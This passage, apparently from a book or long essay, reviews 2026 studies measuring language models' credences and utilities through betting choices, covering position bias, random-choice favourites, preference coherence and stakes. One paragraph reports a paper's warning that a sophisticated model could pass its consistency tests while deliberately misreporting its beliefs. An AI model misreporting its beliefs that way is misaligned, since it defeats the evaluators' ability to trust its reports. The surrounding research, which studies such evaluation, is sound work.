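Instead of looking for a tie, a researcher could make one bet slightly better, as Davidson and colleagues did, and check that the model takes it. This requires two choices:

- $100 if ZOJ, or $110 if ZEJ
- $110 if ZOJ, or $100 if ZEJ

A losing bet pays nothing. If the model always picks the $110 bet, its credence in ZOJ must lie between 100/210 and 110/210, or about 0.476 and 0.524, provided that every dollar is worth the same to it. If extra dollars are worth less, the range is narrower. The test therefore relies on two definite preferences instead of one tie. A model that answers at random and sees each choice once in each order has one chance in 16 of picking the $110 bet all four times, and with more repetitions its chance soon becomes negligible.

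But a model could pass by picking the larger prize and ignoring the die. To rule this out, the researcher can offer a choice between $110 if an ordinary die shows a six and $100 if it shows anything else. A model that still takes the $110 bet is comparing only the prizes.

### Models that always choose the first option

When two options are close in value, some models choose the option labelled "A", and others choose "B". *Utility Engineering* asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose between $3,000 and a car, presenting the options in both orders, and it answered "A" each time. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. The paper interprets "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. Pooling the answers from the two orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split, and utilities fitted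 to the pooled answers predict a model's other choices better.

This is convincing for the car, because changing the sum of money changed the answer. But in the prize swap, a model that doesn't understand the bets may also answer "A" every time, and pooling the orders would then produce a perfect tie. The researcher should therefore report each order's results separately. The slightly better bets also help, because a model that always answers "A" will take the worse bet half the time.

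*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) measured a similar habit in multiple-choice exams by moving the correct answer to a different position. The bias was smaller in larger models, and telling models to think step by step reduced it in almost all of them. But if a model writes out its reasoning about the swap, it may calculate that the two bets are equal and then pick one by habit. The written calculation is useful evidence of the probability the model is using, but it is a report of a credence, and Ramsey wanted to avoid relying on such reports.

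Balancing the order of the bets is harmless if the researcher looks at both orders, but balancing the names of the event can hide unequal credences. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in ZOJ, and the researcher calls ZOJ "the event" in half of the conversations and ZEJ "the event" in the other half. The model will favour the event in the first half and disfavour it equally in the second, so the pooled result will be a tie. The researcher therefore has to keep the event the same throughout, and analyse each pair of syllables separately if they try several.

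### Favourite numbers and coin faces

Like the Stanford students, who often preferred to win on heads, language models have favourites, at least when someone asks them to pick at random. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for random choices 200 times each:

| Request | Most common answer | Share of answers |
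|---|---|---|
| A whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% |
| A whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% |
| A letter of the alphabet | G | 47% |
| A coin flip | Heads | 85% |

When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of its answers.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked seven newer models to simulate a fair coin 50 times in each of four languages. GPT 5.1 answered heads 84% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese. Grok 4 Fast answered heads 34% of the time in English and 72% in Spanish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but mostly answered heads in French.

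Treating these frequencies as credences would be a mistake. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to produce A with 70% probability and B with 30%, one answer at a time, and it produced A all 200 times. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. So a model can say "heads" nearly every time without treating heads as more probable than tails in any other way. Grok's opinion about coins is also unlikely to depend on the language of the question.

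The habit seems to come mainly from *instruction tuning*, the training that turns a model into an assistant. Ansari compared 15 models before and after this training, and all 15 spread their answers less evenly afterwards. One of them, a version of Gemma, chose fairly evenly among the numbers from 1 to 30 before the tuning. Afterwards, it answered 17 with a probability that rounds to 1 when Ansari began its reply with "Answer:".

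These findings rule out letting the model generate the event, so a separate program should draw the number or roll the die. Even then, the model may favour an outcome because of its name. Ansari found that trained models choose odd numbers between 1 and 100 more often than even ones, even after excluding the multiples of 5, the two endpoints and each model's most frequent choice. Whether a hidden number is odd is therefore not obviously a safe event. Nonsense labels may not be safe either. Zheng and colleagues replaced the letters on a set of equivalent options with shapes, Greek letters or random strings, and the models still didn't choose evenly. Often their choices were even more concentrated on one option. A model may still be more likely to answer with one string than another when both mean nothing to people.

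*Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o ranked outcomes almost identically whether the options were labelled A and B, Red and Blue, or Alpha and Beta. This doesn't contradict the other results. Labels matter most when nothing else favours either option, as in the prize swap, whereas most of the outcomes in that paper differed in value.

### Separating a favourite word from a credence

Suppose a model is drawn to any bet that wins on heads, and this adds a constant c to the log-odds:

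log-odds of choosing the better prize on heads = c + k × (2p − 1).

If the model's credence is 0.5, k is 4 and c is 0.4, it will choose heads about 60% of the time. A researcher who ignores c will infer a credence of 0.55.

The researcher can detect this mistake by repeating the swap with two prizes that are closer in value, so that k is only 1. If the model is biased towards the word "heads", its share stays at 60%, because c hasn't changed. If it has a credence of 0.55 and no such bias, its share falls to about 52.5%. This is a further reason to repeat the swap with several pairs of prizes that differ in how strongly the model prefers one prize to the other.

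The comparison assumes that the word "heads" attracts the model equally for every pair of prizes. If heads instead multiplied the gap in value between the prizes, as a win might for a football fan, the effect would grow with k and look exactly like a higher credence. Only the second step of the protocol, in which the model compares each prize with and without the event, could distinguish this effect from a higher credence.

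### Do models have stable preferences between prizes?

All of this requires the model to reliably prefer some prizes to others. *Utility Engineering* looked for such preferences in 23 models, using 500 short descriptions of outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot. It asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, ten times in each order, and fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. The largest language models were the most decisive, and their preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven more recent models. Utilities fitted to some of each model's choices predicted the rest correctly 94.4% of the time on average.

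Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that this shows coherent values, since it is easy to fit utilities to a fixed list of outcomes. To test whether the preferences extend to slightly different outcomes, they took 100 of the descriptions and had a model write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder from each description. For each of 16 models or settings, they compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers a decent generator to some other outcome should also prefer an excellent generator to that outcome, so the share of comparisons in which it chooses the ladder's version should never fall as the steps improve.

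On average, only 59.5% of the sequences passed this test. Scores ranged from 10.1% for a model without instruction tuning to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. Larger models did not consistently do better, but reasoning helped every version of GPT-5.4, raising the smallest version's score from 25.3% to 58.2%. The same models could generally tell which of two steps on the same ladder was better, picking it 97.3% of the time.

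The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure. It can also be too lenient, because a model that always chooses the fixed statement, however good the ladder's outcome becomes, passes with a share of zero at every step. This may have happened with Opus 4.6. With reasoning on, it had the highest score but the fewest sequences with a statistically significant trend, and its average shares were nearly flat. A high score on this test, like a tie in the prize swap, may mean only that the model is not responding to what the researcher changed.

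The reversals are a serious problem for the later stages of Ramsey's method, which place many different outcomes on one scale of utility. They matter less for the first stage, which needs only a few pairs of prizes where the model clearly prefers one. Two distant steps on the same ladder would probably work, since models rarely confuse even neighbouring ones. Different sums of money could also work, if imaginary money matters to a model. Prizes could also be tasks, which a researcher can give to a model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry them out. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, which should make k larger and a tie more informative.

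A forced choice can also make a model appear to have a preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when asked what they preferred. The share of these answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. Neither answer necessarily shows indifference in the swap, because models may choose "Equal Preference" as a safe answer, and "Depends" may mean that the question lacks some detail. GPT-4o's answers about the car are better evidence, because they changed in the right direction when the sum of money changed.

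### Neutral for these prizes, or for every outcome

The second step of the protocol can establish that an event is nearly neutral for the prizes in use. Suppose the researcher adds a small bonus, worth 5% of the gap between the two prizes, to either "$100 and ZEJ" or "$100 and ZOJ", and the model prefers whichever option has the bonus. The event then changes the value of $100 by less than 5% of the gap. If the same holds for the other prize, the gap can differ by at most 10% between ZOJ and ZEJ. A model exactly indifferent to the swap must then have a credence between about 0.476 and 0.524.

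The number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of prizes. For the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, a researcher would need 500 comparisons per event, each with the bonus on either side and the options in either order. Sobel's weaker version of Ramsey's axiom, which covers four outcomes at a time, requires no more comparisons than this.

No list of checks can cover every outcome, as Ramsey's definition does. Even after an event has passed 500 checks, the value of the next prize may depend on that event, as with Elliott's combination of $100,000 and a kick in the shins.

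With a language model, an event that passed every check for neutrality in one conversation may not be neutral in another, even for the same prizes. Sobel's bet on Dan Quayle's hair existed only in other possible worlds, but a few words in a prompt can put a model into such a situation, for example by telling it that the user has staked their savings on ZOJ. The researcher therefore has to repeat the checks whenever the surrounding text changes in a way that could give the model a reason to care how the die lands.

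## Do language models choose as if one credence lay behind their answers?

Researchers can look for signs of a credence without first finding a neutral event. Suppose a language model reads a patient's record and has a credence of 0.3 that the patient has kidney disease. The probability it reports, the bets it accepts and the tests it recommends should then all fit 0.3, even if each answer comes from a separate conversation. Four studies from 2026 tested parts of this idea. Some told the model what to value, while others tried to estimate its utilities or to test the model without using them.

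### Consistent choices when the chances are known

In January 2026, Tak and colleagues tested four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility:

- Completeness requires a definite comparison. The model chooses between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then sees the same options in reverse order. It fails if its choice changes or if it calls the options incomparable.
- Transitivity rules out circles. The model compares three options in pairs, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling the truth and causing a death, and staying silent with the same result.
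- Continuity requires a single switching point. The model chooses between $20 for certain and a gamble on $30 or $10. As the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, it should switch to the gamble once and not switch back.
- Independence means that a shared component makes no difference. A model that prefers $30 to $20 should still do so when it has a 67% chance of either sum and would otherwise get $10.

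Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering broke these axioms less often than models that answered at once, across model families and sizes. The models without reasoning broke them so often that Tak and colleagues based their main utility estimates on a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B.

In the tests of continuity and independence, however, the prompts told the model to maximize its monetary gain. The gamble on $30 or $10 has an average payoff of $20 when the chance of $30 is 50%, so a model can pass by calculating average payoffs. Because these tests also used only stated chances, passing them suggests that a model can maximize expected utility when it knows the probabilities, which Ramsey assumed, but is not evidence about the model's own credences.

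In later experiments, Tak and colleagues gave the models no goal. Qwen3-4B still chose almost as if every dollar had the same value, as de Finetti's hypothesis of rigidity requires. When offered a choice between a sure sum and a gamble whose average payoff was 5% to 15% higher or lower, it nearly always took the option with the higher average. It also showed little loss aversion when offered coin flips on which it could win or lose between $5 and $14.

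But de Finetti also required a single price for buying and selling. Asked to price a mug, a notebook and other small items, Qwen3-4B would sell them for $5.17 on average and buy them for $7.89, so anyone could buy the items from it and sell them back at an average profit of $2.72. People usually make the opposite mistake and ask for more than they would pay. All the models in this experiment set their selling prices below their buying prices, perhaps because their training in helpfulness leads them to quote a selling price that seems fair to the buyer.

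Most of the models also strongly preferred known chances to unknown ones. They could bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls, or from an urn with 50 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people do. One version of Olmo 3 mostly followed the order of the options, which made it look indifferent between the urns.

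A single credence could still explain these choices, because the winning colour was always red. A model with a credence of 0.4 in drawing red from the unknown urn should choose the known one. To rule this out, a researcher would have to repeat the offer with black as the winning colour. If the model chose the known urn again, its credence in black would also have to be below 0.5, and the two credences couldn't add up to 1.

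Instructions in a prompt can change a model's choices even when the prompt states every probability. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as if it felt fear, the model almost never gambled, however good the odds. An observer who didn't know about the instruction might conclude that the model's credence in winning was lower than the stated probability.

### Decisions that reveal more than the stated probability

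*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, from February 2026, tests whether the probability a model reports could be the credence behind its decisions. The researchers gave a model some facts about a patient and asked how probable a disease was. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same facts and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. They assumed nothing about how bad it is to miss a disease or raise a false alarm, and they allowed for some randomness in the model's choices.

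Their first test is whether a model's decision gives information about the patient beyond the stated probability. Suppose a model reports a 30% probability of disease for each of 200 patients and diagnoses the disease in 100 of them. If its credence is the same for all 200, whatever makes it diagnose some and not others must be unrelated to who is ill, so the disease should be equally common in both groups. If 45 of the diagnosed patients have it but only 15 of the others do, the model has used information that its report of 30% leaves out. No utility function can explain the difference, since the same function would apply to all 200 patients.

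The stated probability doesn't have to be accurate. If 60% of the patients in each group are ill, the model still passes the test, even though its stated 30% is much too low.

A model that reports random numbers and makes random diagnoses also passes the first test, so the researchers added a second. As the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that suit a patient who is ill. With only two actions, the share of diagnoses must therefore never fall. The test is harder to apply when the model can also defer, because we don't know whether it treats deferring as more useful for ill patients or healthy ones.

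The researchers therefore sorted the answers into five groups by stated probability. They gave each action a weight between 0 and 1 for how much more it is worth if the patient is ill than if not, and searched for weights that make the average weight of the model's actions rise from each group to the next. Suppose that between two groups, diagnoses rise from 10% to 20% of patients, deferrals rise from 20% to 50%, and decisions to rule out the disease fall from 70% to 30%. With weights of 1 for diagnosing, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling out, the average rises from 0.2 to 0.45. A model fails the test only if no set of weights works for all five groups.

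The paper proves that any test stricter than these two together would need more assumptions. If a model passes both, then a chooser who held the reported probabilities as credences and roughly maximized expected utility could make the same decisions, given some utility function.

The researchers used real records for the tasks on structural heart disease and diabetes. For the tasks on fever and crying in children, they generated cases from probability models that a pediatrician had built. Each task had 200 cases, and they asked about each case five times. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, for 16 combinations of model and task.

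All 16 combinations failed the first test. To see how much this mattered, the researchers predicted who had the disease from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the decision together:

| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from adding the decision | Tasks in which choices clearly shifted in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
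| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The results varied widely around the averages. Knowing the decision reduced the error by about 30% for Llama on diabetes and by 22% for DeepSeek on heart disease, but it made no difference for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes. The improvement was clearly above zero in only half of the 16 combinations of model and task. Correcting the stated probabilities for general over- or underconfidence didn't remove the failures, and risk aversion couldn't explain them.

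The models did better on the second test. Choices clearly shifted in one direction in nine combinations and were compatible with such a shift in six others. Only Llama on fever violated the condition, and the violation was slight.

The paper warns that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass both tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. For example, a model might always report half of its credence, so that 0.6 becomes 0.3 and 0.2 becomes 0.1. Patients to whom it assigned the same credence would still get the same report, and the order of the patients would not change, so both tests would give the same results. The tests can therefore show whether the reports sort patients in the same way as the decisions, but not whether the reported numbers match the model's credences.

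A model's reports can also guide its decisions without obeying the laws of probability. Suppose a model thinks that 40% of patients like this one smoke, and gives smokers a 30% chance of the disease and others a 10% chance. It should then give this patient a 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18% chance. All the models tended to miss such targets by much more than an ordinary statistical program did, and none was consistently the best. Elliott's version of Ramsey's method allows for choosers like these, whose credences guide their choices but break the laws of probability.

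### One number behind sixteen answers

In September, Smolin and Wilder treated the credence as a hidden number that every answer reflects imperfectly, rather than treating the reported probability as the credence and checking it. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged one of the players. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

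They asked nine models 16 questions about each case. Three questions were about probability, and asked for a number, a range and a verbal rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 were decisions with instructions, in three forms that should lead to the same choice if every point and every unit of cost counts equally:

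| Points won for each point at risk | Cost of a missed case compared with a false alarm | Instructed probability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 33.3% |
| 4 | 4 times | 20% |
| 9 | 9 times | 10% |
| 19 | 19 times | 5% |

Let z be the hidden credence. For each of the 13 decisions, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

ln(share of times the model acts / share of times it doesn't) = a + b × ln(z / (1 − z)).

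"Acting" means doing whatever suits the event being true, such as screening the patient or accepting the bet. The numbers a and b can differ between decisions, but b must be positive, so that a higher credence always makes the model more likely to act. Together, a and b determine the decision threshold, the credence at which the model acts half the time. A larger b makes the switch from not acting to acting sharper around the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 and a b of 2, for example, a model acts about 16% of the time at a credence of 0.1 and 75% of the time at 0.3.

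Smolin and Wilder estimated these numbers from most of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured accuracy by *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which is 0.5 for guessing. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

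For the best models, the predictions still explained about 60% to 80% of the variation for a form of decision that Smolin and Wilder had not used to estimate the equation, for a domain they had not used, and for both at once. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each answer is a piece of text with no connection to the others.

Adding a second hidden number for each case didn't improve the predictions, though it should have if a model had judged patients by one quantity when betting and by another when screening. More flexible curves didn't help either. A sceptic could still reply that the hidden number only measures how ill the patient looks on paper, and that calling it a belief adds nothing. Smolin and Wilder accept that their results don't settle this, but one number per case predicts the models' choices as a credence is supposed to.

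They also repeated a version of the February test. For the most capable models, a decision added little information about the true outcome once they knew z, and the remaining link between decision and outcome was below 5% relative to how common the outcome was. This version is easier to pass than the original because they inferred z from all 16 answers, including the decision being tested.

The February failures may also have happened without a model withholding what it knew. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A model may therefore reach a credence of 0.2 in one conversation and 0.4 in the next. If it reports a probability in the first and makes a decision in the second,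 the decision will contain information that the report lacks, even if both are sincere.

Weaker models responded differently to the three forms of decision, often needing a higher credence to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold or cost ratio. The gap largely disappeared in the strongest models. Risk aversion, a dislike of gambling, or a mistake in converting odds into probabilities could raise the threshold for a bet. The equation can't separate these explanations from a credence that falls when the prompt mentions a bet, because it assumes that z is the same in all 16 answers.

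### Why credences and utilities trade off

In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) studied what we can learn from choices alone, without the probability reports that Smolin and Wilder had. He used the logit rule, under which the log-odds of a choice equal s, the chooser's sensitivity, times the difference in expected utility. He gave the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, and tried to estimate the sensitivity, the credences and the remaining utilities together.

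Helzner tested this method on simulated choosers whose credences and utilities he knew. The method recovered their sensitivity well, and its 90% ranges contained the true value in 45 of 50 simulations. The ranges for credences and utilities were wide, and errors in one tended to go with errors in the other.

Choices depend on credences and utilities only through expected utility, as with Clara's bet on the home team. Suppose Dora's raffle ticket can win her a bicycle, with a utility of 1, or a radio, whose utility we don't know. Her choices show that the ticket is worth 0.5 to her. If her credence in winning the radio is 0.4, her credence in winning the bicycle could be 0.3 with the radio worth 0.5, or 0.2 with the radio worth 0.75.

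Sensitivity isn't completely free of this problem. A chooser who takes the better of two options 90% of the time has log-odds of 2.2. This fits a sensitivity of 4.4 if the options differ by 0.5 in expected utility, and a sensitivity of 22 if they differ by 0.1. Fixing the utilities of the best and worst outcomes limits how much the options can differ, and Helzner also had to assume in advance which values were plausible. The good estimates of sensitivity depend partly on those assumptions and on the options he offered.

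Gambles with stated chances should help, because the chooser's credences don't affect how she values them. If Dora is indifferent between the radio for certain and a coin toss for the bicycle, the radio has a utility of 0.5, as with Ramsey's midpoints. Knowing this utility helps us work out her credences about the raffle. Helzner proved that with enough different gambles of this kind, choices determine every utility exactly in the long run.

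Choices with stated chances barely helped in practice. In 100 simulations, Helzner compared 50 choices with unknown chances against a mixture of 25 such choices and 25 with stated chances. The mixture narrowed the ranges for the utilities by only 0.8% and made the estimates no more accurate. It didn't measurably reduce the error in sensitivity either, whereas increasing the number of choices with unknown chances from 25 to 50 reduced that error by 27%.

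A single noisy choice contains little information. Helzner's simulated choosers typically had a sensitivity of about 1, so they preferred the best outcome to the worst only 73% of the time. With that sensitivity, Dora would choose the radio over the coin toss 50% of the time if the radio's utility were 0.5, and 55% of the time if it were 0.7. Twenty-five answers would not be enough to distinguish these rates, because they leave an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points either way. If her sensitivity were 20, the same difference in utility would raise the share from 50% to 98%, and a few answers would be enough. Stated chances may therefore be more useful with highly sensitive choosers. Helzner also hadn't selected his gambles to be as informative as possible, and he suggests offering a choice between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best and worst.

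Helzner then applied the method to two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models chose which insurance claims to investigate and which gambles on urns to take, with 300 choices at each of five temperatures. GPT-4o's estimated sensitivity on the urns fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5, and it also fell on the insurance claims. Claude's showed no clear change, but the insurance task could have detected only an effect larger than GPT-4o's.

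The choices could not have revealed either model's credences. In the urn task, Helzner's equations used 96 numbers to describe how a model forms its credences, but 30 gambles supply only 29 independent differences in expected utility. More choices among the same gambles would not have helped. The method also could not distinguish a dislike of unknown chances from pessimistic credences, so it can't be used to explain why most of the models that Tak and colleagues tested avoided the unknown urn.

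### Where the numbers on the scale come from

Smolin and Wilder could assign the hidden credence they found a value such as 0.3 because they assumed that the probability a model reports equals z on average. Their appendix describes this report as the anchor for the numerical scale. Helzner's result raises the question of how much of their finding would remain without that anchor.

Choices between the bets would still show which patients the model thinks more likely to be ill. They could even show something about how far apart its credences are. Suppose the model values points in proportion to their number, but may give losses more weight than gains. The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't occur, so a credence of 0.2 means odds of 1/4. If the model is indifferent between taking and declining a 2-to-1 bet on one patient, and likewise for a 4-to-1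 bet on another, its odds for the first patient must be twice its odds for the second.

But the bets leave the general level of the odds open. A model that counts all points alike will make the same choices as one that doubles every odds and counts each lost point twice:

| Bet to which the model is indifferent | Credence if all points count alike | Credence if lost points count double |
|---|---|---|
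| 2 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 19 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The same ambiguity made it impossible to read Emil's credence in rain from his bets. The number a in Smolin and Wilder's equation can fully offset the doubling, so their predictions would be just as accurate with the credences in the last column. High accuracy is therefore evidence for a shared quantity that orders the cases, but it doesn't show whether a particular patient's number is 0.20 or 0.33. Cost ratios leave the same ambiguity, because a model might give false alarms more weight than the prompt specifies.

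An instruction to screen everyone whose probability is at least 20% doesn't mention gains or losses, but it requires the model to express its credence as a number and compare that number with 20%. A model that understates its credences when asked to report them may understate them here too. Its report and its screening decision would then agree, but both would be based on a number that is too low.

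The strongest models provide better evidence than this. For GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, the thresholds, measured in reported probabilities, were close to the instructed ones in all three forms of decision. If its real odds were twice the reported ones, it would have to give losses and false alarms twice the weight the prompts specified, in three unrelated domains, to make the same choices. It is simpler to suppose that the model uses roughly the number it reports. The prompts may encourage this by asking for written reasoning before each answer, which lets a model estimate a probability, calculate the threshold for the bet and compare the two.

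The strongest models' reports are useful for predicting or explaining their decisions. For the best models, a single reported probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. But the scale still comes from what the model writes about probabilities and from the assumption that it values points as the prompt describes. Weaker models' thresholds differ between the three forms, and we can't tell whether the reports, the utilities or the arithmetic cause the difference.

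A researcher could also use Ramsey's neutral event to set the level. Suppose the prize swap has shown that a model's credence in the die landing on ZOJ is one half. The researcher then offers the model a bet that loses 1 point if the die doesn't land on ZOJ, and finds that the model is indifferent between taking and refusing the bet when it would win 2 points if the die does. The model must then weigh a lost point twice as heavily as a gained one, and the credences in the last column of the table are the right ones. The researcher would no longer need the model's reports, but would have to assume that it weighs points the same way when it bets on dice and on patients. None of the four studies included such a bet.

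## Do stakes mean anything to a language model?

De Finetti's method needs stakes that are small compared with the rest of the chooser's money. Frida's $10 ticket was a small stake because she had $1,000. A language model has no money, and in most experiments nobody pays it anything, so it is unclear what would make a stake small for a model, or whether its choices depend on the stakes at all.

### Small compared with what?

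Researchers can write imaginary wealth into the prompt, but the model may ignore it and consider only what it could win. Suppose it does, and that it has a credence of 0.6 in rain and a utility equal to the square root of its winnings. A bet that pays X if it rains and nothing otherwise then has an expected utility of 0.6 × √X. A sure payment of 0.36 × X has the same utility, so the model values the two equally. An observer who assumes that utility is linear will divide the sure payment by the prize and infer a credence of 0.36.

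Dora's utility is the square root of everything she has, including the $100 she starts with. If her credence in rain is also 0.6, the two choosers compare as follows:

| Prize | Dora's sure sum, as a share of the prize | The model's sure sum, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| $100 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| $1 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Shrinking the prize brings Dora's ratio closer to her credence, as the small-stakes formula predicts. The model's ratio stays wrong by the same amount however small the prize is, because the model starts from zero and no prize is small compared with that.

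A constant ratio doesn't show that utility is linear, since any utility that is a power of the winnings also gives a constant ratio. But if the ratio changes with the prize while the credence stays the same, utility can't be proportional to winnings.

A researcher could test whether a model's utility is linear in money by replacing rain with an event that has a stated chance of 60%, but the test works only if the model's credence matches the stated chance. Suppose a bet pays $100 if the event happens. A model with linear utility would value the bet at $60, and a model with square-root utility would value it at $36. But a model with linear utility that treated the stated 60% as 36% would also value it at $36. Trying other stated chances won't distinguish the two explanations if the model squares every chance it reads.

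### From $10 to $10 million

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, varied the stakes in this way. They offered models a choice between a sure sum and an even chance of two payoffs, one half the gamble's average and the other one and a half times the average. They tried 41 sure sums for each gamble, 50 times each, and looked for the sum at which the model switched. The table gives how far this sum fell below the gamble's average payoff:

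| Model | Average payoff of $10 | Average payoff of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | Within 4% of zero | Within 4% of zero |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% |

If the four larger models treated the chance as 50% at every size, their utility isn't linear in the sums they read about. It isn't a square root of the winnings either, since that would give a discount of 6.7% every time. Mikaelson and colleagues don't know why these models become more cautious as the stakes rise. They suggest that the models may be reproducing a human pattern from their training data, or that later training may have taught them this caution. In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly risk neutral about a gamble on 20 tokens, so a test with small numbers would not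 have predicted its caution about millions.

For the two smaller models, the evidence for linear utility is that the discount is close to zero, not that it is constant. Even this evidence is weak, because a discount of 4% also fits a utility equal to the winnings raised to the power 0.7. A chooser with that utility and a credence of 0.6 would accept $48 in exchange for a bet that pays $100 if it rains, and the observer would infer a credence of 0.48. This curvature has little effect on the discount in the gambles, because their lower payoff was always half the average. It has more effect on the bet on rain, which pays nothing if it loses, because the utility curve is steepest near zero.

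*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) varied the stakes in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two suspects gets a lighter penalty by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Five models each played ten-round games against a copy of themselves, with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. If utility is proportional to the penalties, the factor doesn't affect which choice is best. But the models' rates of cooperation changed substantially with the factor, often in opposite directions.

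This doesn't rule out linear utility if a model's choices are noisy. Under the logit rule, multiplying all utilities by 10 also multiplies the log-odds by 10, so a model will choose its favoured action more often. But this doesn't easily explain why some models reversed their response to the prompt. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. At larger scales, the Claude and Gemini models did the opposite. The size of the numbers seems to affect these models in some way other than as an amount of utility.

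### Payoffs that someone carried out

In experiments with people, economists usually pay participants according to at least some of their choices. To find out whether real payoffs affect a language model's choices, a researcher would have to offer the same model the same choices with and without them, and tell it which were real. No one seems to have published this comparison, although several projects have let models make choices with real consequences.

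In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on prediction markets, where people buy and sell tickets on future events. Over 57 days, the models lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their money on one exchange, Kalshi. Four newer models traded with simulated money for three days, and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made no trades on Kalshi. We can't attribute its lack of trades to the simulated money, because the models and the periods were different too.

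*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a larger case: 3,505 agents running the same Qwen model traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days. A later system from the same laboratory mostly used simulated accounts, but it also traded in a different kind of market, so comparing the two wouldn't isolate the effect of real money either.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* came closer to the right design for testing whether real stakes matter. Claude models bought and sold goods on people's behalf in four parallel versions of a market, only one of which led to a real exchange. Comparing the versions could not reveal an effect of real payoffs unless the agents had information about which version was real, because a model given the same prices and balance in both cases has no reason to choose differently.

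In all these projects, the gains and losses belonged to people. The balance affected the model only by limiting what it could buy next, and a simulated balance does the same. By contrast, the models that Wang and colleagues tested had to do the tasks they chose.

Merely describing a consequence can change a model's choices. Mikaelson and colleagues offered nine models gambles on tokens, then told them that the tokens would determine how many extra processor cores someone received, how strongly a model's later answers would be steered towards helpfulness, or how much money a person got. They delivered none of these. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change, 18 of them towards caution. Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't respond to the processors or the steering, but when each token meant $10 for a person, it accepted 0.67 fewer guaranteed tokens in place of a gamble averaging 10 tokens. GPT-5.6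 Sol didn't respond to any of the consequences.

Removing the payment from a prompt had little effect in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025). A GPT model's score for risky choices fell by only 0.004 on an index where 1 means that some utility function fits all of a model's choices. Raising the stakes made a Qwen model's choices substantially less consistent.

Rewards also don't seem to make models try harder. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports an experiment where models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations in return for outcomes they had ranked high or low. Better rewards didn't improve the work, even when the models could reason first, although other cues in the prompt did change its quality. Experimenters can answer Ramsey's worry about trifles by raising the stakes for people, but there is little reason to expect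 a larger promised reward to make a language model answer more carefully, although its choices could still follow a stable ranking.

### A dollar for working code

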